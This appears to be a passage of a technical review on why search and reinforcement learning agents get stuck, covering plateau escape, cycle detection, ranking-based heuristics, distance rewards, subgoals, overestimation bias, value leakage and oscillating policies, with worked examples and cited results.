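A planner that works out its route in memory can jump back to an earlier state, while a robot stuck in a dead end has to drive back out. *Enforced hill-climbing*, a common planning method, moves to better-rated states until it reaches a plateau, where no neighbouring state is rated better. It then switches to breadth-first search, examining every state one step away, then two, and so on until it finds an improvement. Coles and Smith (2011), in *Marvin*, describe the result as long periods of exhaustive search between short periods of quick progress. Their planner remembers action sequences that led off earlier plateaus and tries them again on similar ones.

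The alternative is to take a random walk of limited length and, if it finds nothing better, start again from the same state. Platnick, Tomasz and colleagues (2025), in *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions*, compared the expected number of states each method generates. Let N be the number of states nearer than the closest improvement, M the number of states at that distance, and g the number of those that are improvements, scattered at random. Breadth-first search then generates on average

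N + (M + 1)/(g + 1)

states. It always has to go through all N nearer states, however many improvements lie beyond them. Random walks of at most ℓ steps, each with probability p of success, generate at most ℓ/p + 1 on average.

Platnick and colleagues use the example of a tree in which every state has four successors and the closest improvements are six steps away. Here N = 1,365 and M = 4,096. With walks of exactly six steps, the formulas give these averages:

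| Improvements among the 4,096 states | Breadth-first search | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,414 | 24,577 |
| 10 | 1,737 | 2,459 |
| 20 | 1,560 | 1,230 |
| 100 | 1,406 | 247 |

Random walks become faster once about 0.4% of the states at that distance are improvements, and this threshold falls as the distance grows. But the best walk length is rarely known. Five-step walks would never succeed here, and walks longer than necessary waste time. A standard remedy is the Luby sequence of lengths, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, which mixes many short walks with a few long ones. Its expected time exceeds that of the best fixed length by at most a logarithmic factor.

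Random walks also waste effort when many routes lead to the same state, because they don't record where they have been. On planning benchmarks, neither random walks nor breadth-first search was better throughout. In the harder of two problem sets, enforced hill-climbing with Luby restarts solved up to 108 of 220 problems in domains where the way off a plateau can be arbitrarily long, compared with 97 for breadth-first search. Most of this advantage came from two domains. Breadth-first search did better where the heuristic failed to recognise dead ends, which are states from which the goal can't be reached. It solved 25 of 90 such problems, compared with at most 22 for enforced hill-climbing with Luby restarts. Platnick and colleagues suggest that the shortest way off a plateau may use less of a resource such as fuel, but they haven't tested this.

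### Detecting cycles

An agent can also escape a loop without estimates if it can recognise a state it has visited before. Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, study an agent that stores one action for each state and a list of states visited since its last reward. On the first visit to a state, it takes the stored action. If it returns before earning a reward, it picks an action at random and stores that instead. After a reward, the agent clears the list but keeps the stored actions.

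In the pocket, an agent whose stored actions all point to the closed end goes from C to B to A. If it then steps back to B, it recognises the cell and chooses at random, so it has an even chance of turning towards the exit. It may go back and forth several times before it gets out.

Ameloot and Van den Bussche prove that this agent, like their Value-Ramp learner, eventually stops walking in cycles if every state has an action that reliably leads nearer the reward. The proof works outwards from the goal. The agent first settles on a rewarding action in the states that have one, then on actions that reliably lead to those states, and so on. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every option in any situation that recurs forever. The final route need not be the shortest, and the proof puts no limit on how long the learning takes. It also requires the agent to recognise states exactly,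 so a robot whose camera image differs slightly at every visit might never detect that it is going in circles.

### Learning to rank

A learned heuristic can have its own depressions, because training on the costs along solved routes leaves out the states just off those routes. If the solved route in the pocket goes from C to D to E, training on its costs never corrects the misleading estimate for B.

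Training on rankings includes B. For a greedy search, Chrestien and colleagues penalize each pair of an on-route state s and an off-route state s′ by

log(1 + exp(h(s) − h(s′))).

With estimates of 5 for D and 3 for B, the penalty is about 2.1. If training raises B's estimate to 7, the penalty falls to about 0.13, although 7 may still be far from B's true cost.

Ranking is also an easier target, because many different sets of numbers give the same order. True dead ends cause less trouble too, because a ranking only has to place them last. Training on cost requires replacing their infinite cost with some large number, which can destabilize training.

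In *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (2016), Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez had already found that heuristics trained to rank solved significantly more planning problems than those trained to predict cost. Chrestien and colleagues trained both kinds on 15 × 15 mazes and tested them on 60 × 60 mazes. With greedy search, the ranking heuristic solved 48% of the larger mazes and the cost heuristic solved 34%. The two did equally well on several easier problems.

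The ranking has to suit the search method. A* search, which adds the length of the path so far to the estimate, solved 49% of the large mazes with a heuristic trained for A* but only 37% with one trained for greedy search.

### Distance to the goal as a reward

The wall can trap a reinforcement learning agent in much the same way if its designer uses distance to the goal as a reward. The attraction is that distance, unlike a sparse reward, gives the agent feedback on every attempt. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and otherwise minus the distance from the goal at the end of the episode. (The agent receives it only once per episode, so it can't collect it repeatedly by going round in a loop.)

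Reaching the goal still earns the highest reward. But training changes the agent's policy gradually, by making the actions from better-scoring episodes more likely. In the pocket, an episode that ends in A scores −2 and one that ends at the exit scores −6, so training makes the agent more likely to end in A. The policy settles at a local maximum of the reward, where small changes in behaviour only lower the score.

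Trott and colleagues' fix, *Sibling Rivalry*, runs two episodes with the same policy, start and goal. Each treats the other's end point as a place to avoid. An episode that ends in state s without reaching the goal g now scores

min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, s̄)],

where s̄ is the end point of the other episode. Suppose the other episode ended in A. Ending in A as well scores −2 + 0 = −2, ending in C scores −4 + 2 = −2, and ending at the exit scores −6 + 4 = −2. The pull towards A is gone. An episode that gets round the wall and stops one cell past the goal scores 0, because it is nearer to the goal than to A.

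Training always uses the episode that ended further from the goal. It uses the closer one only if it reached the goal or the two ended within a chosen distance ε of each other. This keeps the policy from settling at the wall. Once both episodes regularly reach the goal, the reward returns to the original sparse one.

The experiments compared Sibling Rivalry with plain distance rewards and with methods designed for sparse rewards, using five training runs each. In a two-dimensional maze, the agent with the plain distance reward never reached the goal and always ended up in a corridor at the top of the maze. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to reach the goal in all five runs. Two other methods each succeeded in one run. One relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever they ended, and the other rewards the agent for surprising outcomes. The results were similar for a simulated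 four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, where the plain distance reward failed again.

A distance reward can also mislead an agent when there is no wall. In another task, the agent moved over a 13 × 13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. It never needed to increase its distance from the goal, measured as the number of wrong pixels. But early in training, when its behaviour was close to random, switching a pixel usually made the picture worse. Agents with the plain distance reward learned not to touch the pixels and made no progress. In a Minecraft building task, the agent likewise stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry overcame the problem in both tasks.

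The method needs complete episodes and control over where they start, which may be difficult with a physical robot. It also depends on the choice of ε. In the longest U-shaped maze, where the trap was closer to the goal in a straight line than almost every other position, the agent did well only with a carefully chosen ε.

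## Values that are missing or too faint far from the goal

Without a distance reward to guide it, an agent with a sparse reward has to find the goal once before it can learn any useful values.

If an agent's value estimates all start at 0, a move that earns nothing has the target 0 + γ × 0 = 0, which equals the old estimate, so the update changes nothing. After a million such moves, all the actions still tie. An agent that breaks ties by a fixed rule may never reach the goal. One that breaks them at random takes a random walk, which needs about as many moves as the square of the distance to the goal in an ordinary corridor but can need exponentially many in other environments.

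### Reaching the goal for the first time

Suppose the start of a corridor is d moves from the goal. At the start, the agent can only move forward. In each of the other d − 1 cells, one action moves it forward and the other returns it to the start. An agent that picks at random must choose forward d − 1 times in a row to reach the goal. This takes 3 × 2^(d−1) − 2 moves on average, which is 1,534 for d = 10 and about 1.6 million for d = 20.

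Earlier work had concluded that reinforcement learning without prior knowledge needs at least exponential time for such problems, unless the designer extends the learning method. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that a much smaller change is enough in deterministic worlds. The designer can penalize every action, or keep the goal reward and start the agent with high estimates instead of zeros. Either way, Q-learning first reaches the goal in a number of moves at most proportional to ed, where e is the number of state-action pairs and d is the largest distance from any state to the goal. In a world with n states where no two actions in a state have the same result, e is at most n² and d is less than n, so the bound is of order n³.

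To see why charging for actions helps, let c(s, a) be the agent's estimate of the total cost of taking action a in state s and then heading for the goal. Every action costs 1, there is no discount, and all the estimates start at 0. When action a takes the agent to s′, it sets

c(s, a) ← 1 + the lowest c among the actions in s′.

This is Q-learning with a step size of 1, where c is −Q. Trying an action for the first time raises its estimate to at least 1. The untried actions in that state are still at 0, and a greedy agent picks the lowest estimate, so it will try one of them on its next visit without a separate instruction to explore.

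As with LRTA*, the number of moves up to the first arrival equals the total rise in the estimates, provided that every action changes the agent's state. Allowing actions that leave the agent where it is at most doubles the number. No estimate exceeds the true cost, and no true cost exceeds d + 1, so the agent arrives within e(d + 1) moves. In the corridor above with d = 20, there are 39 state-action pairs, and their true costs add up to 609. The agent therefore arrives within 609 moves however it breaks ties, while random choices take an average of 1.6 million moves.

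High initial estimates have the same effect. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 1. An unrewarded move lowers the estimate for that action to 0.9 or less, so untried actions look better. All the estimates are powers of 0.9, and their exponents follow the same rule as c. Until its first arrival, this agent makes exactly the same moves as the one that pays for each action, if both break ties in the same way. (Novelty bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, also steer it towards what it hasn't tried.)

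These guarantees are for agents that store a separate number for each state-action pair. In a neural network, lowering the estimate for one action also tends to lower the estimates for similar actions, so an action's estimate may stop being optimistic before the agent has tried it. The number of states can also be enormous. A room with 20 light switches has more than a million, so a bound that is polynomial in the number of states may be too large to be useful. Also, if each action is penalized and the agent can end the episode without reaching the goal, such as by falling down the stairs, it may learn to do that to avoid further penalties.

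### Rare rewards and late rewards

A reward can be sparse because few outcomes earn it or because it arrives only after many actions. Lengthening the corridor makes both problems worse, so we can't tell from that example which matters more. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, analyse a model that separates them. Their agent picks a sequence of M velocities in advance, moves accordingly, and earns a reward that depends mostly on how close to a target it ends up. Shrinking the target makes the reward rarer (*spatial* sparsity), while increasing M spreads the same reward over more actions (*temporal* sparsity).

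The agent has no value estimates and adjusts its policy directly, making actions more likely if they came before a high reward. Let x be the initial distance between its average end point and the target, measured in target widths. (The width includes the random variation in the agent's own movements, since more variation means more accidental hits.) If x is large, the learning time is roughly proportional to

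e^(x²/2) / x².

By this formula, an agent that starts six widths away needs nearly 10,000 times as long as one that starts four widths away. The time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it doesn't depend on M. With many time steps, the agent first learns to hit the target and then spends a fairly short phase straightening its path.

More exploration can remove most of the delay. If the agent varies its movements more when it is farther away, and always by the right amount, the learning time grows only with about the cube of x. A distance of six widths then takes between three and four times as long as a distance of four. This ideal schedule concentrates the variation along the line to the target, so the agent must know where the target is. Vastola and Rajan show that a similar effect can arise without a schedule if the target's position varies a lot between episodes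 and the agent can observe features that predict it. While the agent learns to use these features, its end points temporarily vary more, so it hits the target more often.

The result does not mean that long corridors are easy. In the model, the initial spread of end points does not depend on the number of steps, but in a corridor with resets, each extra cell halves the share of random attempts that succeed. The model's agent also can't react to anything during an episode, and each time step has its own parameters.

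### Small differences and large errors

An agent that has learned from some successful journeys no longer has flat value estimates, but far from the goal they may still be too inaccurate to guide it. In *HIQL*, Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and must then reach whatever goal a user sets. The agent's value estimate, V(s, g), depends on both the state s and the goal g. Because the agent finishes learning before it acts, it can't discover by trial that it has overrated an action.

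The analysis uses a simple case in which an agent on a line steps left or right, earning −1 per step and 0 at the goal. Rewards are not discounted, so the true value at distance T from the goal is −T. Each value estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σT.

From distance T, a step towards the goal leads to a true value of −(T − 1) and a step away leads to −(T + 1). These differ by 2 at any distance. The errors in the two estimates have variances of σ²(T − 1)² and σ²(T + 1)², so the difference between the errors has a variance of 2σ²(T² + 1). The agent steps the wrong way if the noise outweighs the true difference of 2, and the probability of this is

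Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With σ = 0.1, this is about 0.08 at a distance of 10 and 0.44 at a distance of 100. The typical error is only 10% of the true value, yet from 100 steps away the agent does little better than tossing a coin.

If the errors were fresh at every step, the agent would still arrive. At distance 100 it would gain about one cell every nine steps, and its choices would improve on the way. But a trained network that has stopped learning repeats its errors at every visit, so they don't average out over time, and a single cell where the estimates point the wrong way is a permanent trap for a greedy agent on a line. In this model, the chance that every cell on the way points towards the goal is at most about 80% from 10 cells away and 11% from 20. (These figures come from multiplying the chances for the individual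 cells. Comparisons two cells apart share an estimate, which makes the true figures lower.)

Assuming that errors are independent is too pessimistic in one respect. A real network tends to make similar errors in neighbouring states, and an error that two neighbours share cancels out when the agent compares their values.

### Subgoals

Park and colleagues address this by using the same noisy estimates twice. The agent first picks a subgoal k steps away based on the subgoal's estimated distance to the final goal, then picks an action based on how close it should bring the agent to that subgoal.

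Suppose the goal is 100 steps away and k is 10. The agent compares subgoals 10 cells to its left and right, whose true values differ by 20 instead of 2. The noise is about the same as before, so the chance of picking the wrong subgoal falls from 0.44 to 0.08. The agent then compares its neighbouring cells by their distance to the chosen subgoal. Because the subgoal is only 10 steps away, the errors are small, and the chance of a mistake is again 0.08. The chance of a wrong step is therefore at most the sum of the two, about 0.16.

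The exact figure is about 0.147, from a formula in Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. It is lower because two mistakes cancel. An agent that picks the subgoal behind it and then steps away from that subgoal is moving towards the goal. The same formula shows how the benefit fades with distance, here for σ = 0.1 and subgoals 10 steps away:

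| Distance to goal | Wrong step without subgoals | Wrong subgoal | Wrong step with subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

More distant subgoals are easier to rank but harder to reach. In this model, the best spacing is about the square root of the distance to the goal. For a goal 1,000 steps away, subgoals would be about 32 steps away, and using them lowers the chance of a wrong step only from 0.45 to 0.44.

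HIQL, the method that Park and colleagues built on this idea, trains one policy to choose subgoals and another to choose actions. Both imitate the recordings, giving more weight to stretches over which the estimated value rises. In one large maze, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in 88% of attempts with HIQL and 51% with a comparable method that doesn't use subgoals. In an even larger maze, the rates were 53% and 22%.

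Park and colleagues also checked the mechanism directly, in mazes that the agents saw as images, and found that the estimates became noisier with distance. For goals at least 50 steps away in unfamiliar mazes, HIQL chose the correct action 60% of the time, compared with 48% without subgoals. When they included nearer goals, the advantage was smaller (68% with subgoals and 60% without), as the analysis predicts.

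### Values in the wrong order

HIQL did much worse on OGBench, a later and harder set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause in eight of its maze tasks. HIQL succeeded in less than 20% of attempts on many of them. When they kept the policy that chooses actions but gave it correct subgoals, always the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest route, success rose to around 90%. The robots could already walk to nearby points, so most of the failures came from HIQL setting the wrong subgoals.

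The cause was that HIQL's value estimates often put states in the wrong order. Ahn and colleagues recorded near-optimal journeys of 250 to 2,000 steps and compared the estimates for earlier and later states on each one. The later state is closer to the goal, so it should have the higher value. It usually did near the goal, but beyond a certain distance it often didn't. Training then gives a good subgoal less weight because it seems to lead away from the goal.

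Bootstrapping helps explain why the errors grow. Each estimate depends on the estimate one step nearer the goal, so a value 1,000 steps away depends on a chain of 1,000 updates. Ahn and colleagues shorten the chain by basing each update on the estimate 15 or 20 steps ahead in the recording, with a single reward of −1 for the whole stretch. With 20-step updates, the chain is about 50 updates long. The table shows the success rate and the share of state pairs in the right order for HIQL with ordinary and longer updates.

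| Task | Success, ordinary updates | Success, longer updates | Right order, ordinary updates | Right order, longer updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 4% | 75% | 75% | 97% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 2% | 37% | 91% | 94% |
| Humanoid robot, large maze | 12% | 57% | 76% | 89% |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 28% | 79% | 71% | 94% |

Weaker discounting alone did not have this effect. When Ahn and colleagues trained HIQL with a discount factor closer to 1, chosen to match the discounting in the longer updates, success rates on these tasks were between 0% and 22%. The order starts to get worse again when updates look too far ahead.

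A high share of correctly ordered pairs doesn't guarantee success. In the second row of the table, HIQL ordered 91% of pairs correctly but succeeded in only 2% of attempts. A few badly placed errors can trap a robot. The measure also covers only states on good routes, so it can't detect when the agent overrates a state off those routes.

Another way to strengthen the signal is to change the rewards used in training. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (Zhang, 2026) considers two courses of action that earn the same penalty at every step until time T, when one reaches the goal and the other fails. At time t their values differ by only γ^(T−t), so a modest estimation error can hide the difference. The method removes the penalty from a recorded step if a separately trained value estimate is sufficiently higher 25 steps later, so useful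 early steps get credit immediately. It needs no subgoals when the agent acts. On average it outperformed a comparable method without the reward change, and it was competitive with methods that use subgoals. But it still needs value estimates to identify progress, and the best policy under the altered rewards may not be best for the original task.

### Choosing subgoals without values

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues avoid comparing distant values. Their planner generates subgoals with a model that has learned from the recordings where an agent tends to be k steps later. At each stage of generation, the model makes one prediction using the goal and one ignoring it. The planner exaggerates the difference between them, which pushes the subgoal towards states typical of journeys to that goal. A second policy still uses value estimates to reach the subgoal, but only over short distances.

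In their version of the line example, this planner makes fewer wrong steps than HIQL if and only if it picks the wrong direction less often than a comparison of noisy values would. That is easier at long distances, where comparing values is close to guessing. The advantage isn't guaranteed even there, because the generated subgoals may also get worse with distance or where there is little recorded data.

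Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on 18 OGBench datasets. The average success rate was about 61% for their planner, 51% for Ahn and colleagues' method and 36% for HIQL. In the giant humanoid maze, however, the planner succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 81% for Ahn and colleagues' method. In a task where a robot arm moves a single cube, a method with no subgoals succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 41% for the planner and 12% for HIQL. Over short distances, values can be reliable enough without subgoals, and choosing one then adds another opportunity for error.

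The planner also has to balance direction against feasibility, because a subgoal in the right direction doesn't help if the robot can't reach it. In a giant maze, exaggerating the difference threefold raised the success rate from 46% to 69%. Exaggerating it tenfold cut the rate to 27%, and the share of subgoals that were valid and that the robot reached fell from 69% to 41%.

### When distant goals say little about the next action

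Distant goals cause other problems besides noise. Many of these methods choose training goals by treating a later state in a recorded journey as if it had been the goal. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) shows that very distant training goals can teach a policy to pay too little attention to the goal.

Suppose recordings show a robot arm moving three cubes to their places in random order. If the training goal is the arrangement after the first move, it shows which cube the arm picked up, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information about the action when the cubes are equally likely. The final arrangement gives no information about which cube came first, because every order leads to it. With that as the training goal, a policy that imitates the recordings by producing an average movement may reach for a point between the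 cubes.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this information never increases with distance if the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state. Once the state after k steps is known, a later state adds no information about the first action. Some information is lost if journeys that began with different actions later merge. This happens when there are several ways to do a task, as with the cubes, or when an agent makes a mistake and then corrects it.

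Zhou and colleagues tested whether policies that ignore distant goals still respond to near ones. They used a planner that always supplied correct subgoals at a fixed distance, and varied only how far away the training goals had been. Policies trained on more distant goals were worse at reaching the nearby subgoals. Their actions were also less sensitive to changes in the goal relative to changes in the current state, at every distance tested. The drop in performance was severe for pure imitation and milder for policies that also used value estimates. Such an agent can move skilfully but fail to reach the goal its user sets, even with perfect subgoals.

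Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to first train a policy on nearby goals only. They then train the long-distance policy to match both the first policy's actions and how those actions change when the state changes slightly. Adding the requirement to match these changes to an existing method raised success from 40% to 57% with two cubes and from 4% to 30% with three, but only from 0% to 3% with four. It also raised success in a giant maze from 73% to 87%, although they note that differences in network design may account for part of the gains in locomotion tasks.

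### Doubling back near the goal

An agent can also lose its way close to the goal. In *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) describe a simulated four-legged robot that came within five metres of its goal in a large maze. Its value estimate fluctuated without a clear upward trend and at one point fell almost to zero. The robot went in and out of the goal room, doubled back and ran out of time. In another episode with the same method, the robot looped in a small area near its starting point throughout.

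The robot had learned from recordings without rewards. To give it a task, researchers supply a sample of states labelled with their rewards, and the method estimates the reward of any state as a weighted sum of features its network has learned. The fluctuating number was therefore an estimate of the immediate reward, not a value in the strict sense. The weights also determine which of its learned behaviours the robot uses. When the reward is sparse, fewer than 1% of the labels differ from the background. Features unrelated to the goal can match these few labels by chance, which blurs the estimate. For this robot, the estimate stayed high across most of the goal room, with no clear peak at the goal.

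Nakshbandi and colleagues added a training penalty that makes the network describe each state with fewer strongly active features. Average success across nine OGBench domains rose from 38% to 48%, and success in the task where the robot had doubled back rose from 41% to 56%. The new estimates tracked distance to the goal better in most domains. This advantage stayed about the same from 10,000 labels up to the full dataset, so supplying more labels would probably not have had the same effect.

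The explanation is less certain than the improvement. The two episodes are single examples, and Nakshbandi and colleagues measured straight-line distance to the goal, which can be misleading in a maze. When the robot learned the large maze from a different type of recording, success rose from 57% to 71% even though the new estimates did not track distance significantly better than the old ones.

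## How value learning creates false peaks and reversing policies

Noise and poor features can make an agent double back near a goal, but so can errors produced by the learning rule itself. The rule takes the highest of several value estimates, copies values from state to state, and fits the states the agent visits most. Any of these steps can turn a small error into a false peak, and further training may strengthen the peak or make the agent reverse its policy repeatedly.

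### The highest of several noisy estimates

The target in Q-learning contains the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. Even if the errors in those estimates average zero, the error in the highest one usually doesn't. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the excess for a simple case. Suppose n actions are all equally good, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. Each error can be written as −ε + 2εu, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the largest error averages

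c = −ε + 2εn/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With ε = 0.1, the expected overestimate c is about 0.033 for two actions, 0.067 for five and 0.082 for ten. The target discounts the next state's value by γ, so it is too high by γc. The overestimate disappears if one action is better than the rest by more than 2ε. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves lead to similar places, than in board games, where few moves are good.

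Bootstrapping then feeds each excess into the next target. Suppose a large room contains no reward, five moves are equally good everywhere in it, and a door leads straight to a goal worth 1. If x is the average estimate for a move inside the room, each update replaces x with γ(x + c), which settles at

x = γc/(1 − γ).

With c = 0.067 and assuming fresh errors at every update, x is 0.6 for γ = 0.9 but 6.6 for γ = 0.99. The move into the goal has no excess, because the episode ends there and the target is exactly 1. With γ = 0.99, a greedy agent at the door therefore turns back into the room and stays there, earning nothing. The room looks better than the goal once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), about 0.94 here. Thrun and Schwartz derive the same limit for an agent that overestimates by the maximum amount along its whole path.

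A lower discount factor, however, shrinks the differences in value between states far from the goal. For a path of L moves, Thrun and Schwartz require the true difference at the start, γ^(L−1) − γ^L, to be at least γc. With five actions and ε = 0.1, γ must be between 0.82 and 0.85 for a path of seven moves, and no γ works for eight. A path of 60 moves requires ε below 0.0094. These are worst-case conditions, but a simulated robot with five actions showed a similar pattern. It failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher, even with the most successful learning method tested. With a less successful method, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

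Thrun and Schwartz suggested replacing the discount with a cost for each step, which keeps neighbouring values apart at any distance. In the room, however, each update would add c and subtract the cost, so the estimates would grow without limit unless the cost was larger than c.

The best-known remedy is Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010. It keeps two estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to value it, so a chance overestimate in the first doesn't enter the target. But when the first estimate picks an inferior action, the target is too low. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes a later method that aims to reduce this underestimation and eliminate the suboptimal solutions that Double Q-learning can settle on. The paper also covers methods that average several estimates, which reduces the bias but requires training more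 estimates.

Double DQN, the usual version for neural networks, chooses an action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. The two copies have related errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls the method only a partial fix. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also warns that it still depends on the quality of the target.

More experience helps slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower limit on the excess for a simple problem where an agent stores its estimates in a table and k actions have equally good but noisy rewards. After n episodes, the expected excess is at least of the order of

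σ√(k log k)/√n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Halving this limit takes four times as many episodes, while going from 10 actions to 100 makes it about 4.5 times as high.

### Values that leak through walls

Neural networks tend to give similar values to similar inputs. If the input is the agent's coordinates, two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are almost identical inputs, even when the path between them is long. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018), Penedones, Vincent and colleagues recorded 100 random walks on maps with walls and reward zones, then trained networks to predict the return from each position.

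On one map, a wall separated two rooms and only the lower room had a reward, so every value in the upper room should have been 0. With Monte Carlo training, which learns from complete returns, errors in the values stayed in a narrow strip along the wall. With temporal-difference learning, they spread much further into the upper room. Penedones and colleagues call this spread *leakage propagation*.

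They prove that it must happen on a simple chain of states 0, 1, 2 and so on, which leads away from a wall. There are no rewards, so all true values are 0, but the network is stuck with a value of α at state 0. From every other state, the walker moves away from the wall with probability p, which is below one half, and towards it with probability q = 1 − p. The estimates settle where each equals its discounted average target:

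v(s) = γ[p v(s+1) + q v(s−1)].

The solution is v(s) = αrˢ, where

r = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ).

With p = 0.4, the error ten steps from the wall is 5% of α when γ = 0.9, 64% when γ = 0.99 and 95% when γ = 0.999. Monte Carlo training would give 0 everywhere except at state 0.

For random walks like these, temporal-difference learning minimizes a weighted sum of two errors, with weight γ on errors in the differences in value between successive states and only 1 − γ on errors in the values themselves. If the network can't represent a sharp drop at the wall, it can lower the total error by spreading the drop over many states.

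The leaked values rise towards the wall, so a greedy agent following them would walk up to the wall and stop making progress. This could happen even where a route to the reward exists. On an S-shaped map, values leaked into the middle corridor through the walls on both sides. The true values there were close to 0, so a small leak could easily outweigh the differences that should guide an agent along the corridor.

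Monte Carlo training and a lower γ both limit how far the leak spreads, but Monte Carlo targets are noisier and a lower γ shrinks values far from the goal. Another approach is to change the input so that the two sides of a wall no longer look alike. Penedones and colleagues tested whether a network could learn such a representation without rewards or privileged information about the map.

### Values that no available policy can achieve

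Bootstrapping can also combine choices that the agent cannot make together. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls this *delusional bias* and illustrates it with four states in a row. "Go on" moves the agent to the next state, except in state 4, where it earns 2 and ends the episode. "Stop" ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4 instead. Rewards are not discounted.

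Going on every time would earn 2, but the agent's estimates depend on only two adjustable weights, w₁ and w₂:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for going on | 0.8w₁ | 0.8w₁ | −w₁ | −w₁ |
| Estimate for stopping | w₂ | 0 | 0 | w₂ |

The agent goes on from state 2 only if w₁ is positive and from state 3 only if w₁ is negative, so it can't do both. Its best policy is to stop in state 1 and go on if it lands in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. The weights w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 0.5 produce this policy.

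Q-learning moves away from these weights. With w₁ = −2, the estimate for going on from state 3 is 2, so the target for going on from state 2 is also 2. The current estimate for state 2 is −1.6, so the update raises w₁. But raising w₁ lowers the state 3 estimate that produced the target. When half of the agent's training moves are random, w₁ settles at about −0.235 and w₂ at about 0.279. In state 4, the agent rates stopping at 0.279 and going on at 0.235, so it stops, one move away from a reward of 2. Its average return is only 0.3.

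The same estimates can produce a false peak if training goes through the states in a different order. If the agent trains fully on state 4, then 3, then 2, then 1, a value of 2 propagates back to state 1, and w₁ ends at 2.5. The agent now estimates that setting out from state 1 is worth 2, so it sets out, but it stops in state 3 and gets nothing. If "stop" in state 3 meant stepping back to state 2, an agent with these weights would move back and forth between states 2 and 3 forever.

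Double Q-learning can't fix this, because the problem doesn't come from noise. More data doesn't help either. A larger network can express more combinations of choices, but Lu and colleagues show that any network of fixed size has some combination it can't express.

The remedy proposed by Lu and colleagues stores several candidate values for each action, along with the weights that would justify each one. It discards a candidate when no setting of the weights allows all the choices behind it. When values are stored in a table and only the policy is limited, this method finds the best policy the agent can follow. However, it must repeatedly check whether sets of choices are compatible, and the number of candidates can grow quickly, so they suggest approximations for larger problems.

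### From "always right" to "always left"

Many agents use *policy iteration*, alternating between estimating the values of their current policy and switching to the greedy policy for those estimates. When the values are approximate, this process can cycle through worse policies, which can't happen with exact values.

*Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2000) gives an example with four states in a row, numbered 0 to 3. The agent earns 1 for each step it spends in state 1 or 2, and nothing at either end. Each move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time and the other way 10%. The best policy is to go right from states 0 and 1 and left from states 2 and 3, which keeps the agent in the middle 90% of the time.

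Suppose the agent starts with "always right" and can only represent values that lie on a parabola. It soon spends most of its time in state 3, so a fit weighted by visits pays little attention to states 0 and 1. Fitting a parabola directly to the true values, with γ = 0.9, gives these numbers:

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent there | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.9% | 88.9% |
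| True value of "always right" | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.04 | 0.97 |
| Fit weighted by visits | 3.01 | 2.74 | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| Fit with equal weights | 2.62 | 2.75 | 2.18 | 0.92 |

The fit weighted by visits is almost perfect where the agent spends its time. But it gives state 0 a higher value than state 1, so the estimates rise all the way to the left-hand end and the greedy policy becomes "always left". The problem is symmetrical, so evaluating "always left" leads back to "always right". Each policy earns a reward on only about 11% of steps, and the agent can keep switching between them forever.

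The fit with equal weights has larger errors in states 2 and 3 but puts state 1 above state 0. The next policy goes right from state 0 and left from the others, and the one after that is the best policy. (Koller and Parr fit the values through the update equation rather than directly, but they get the same sequence of policies.)

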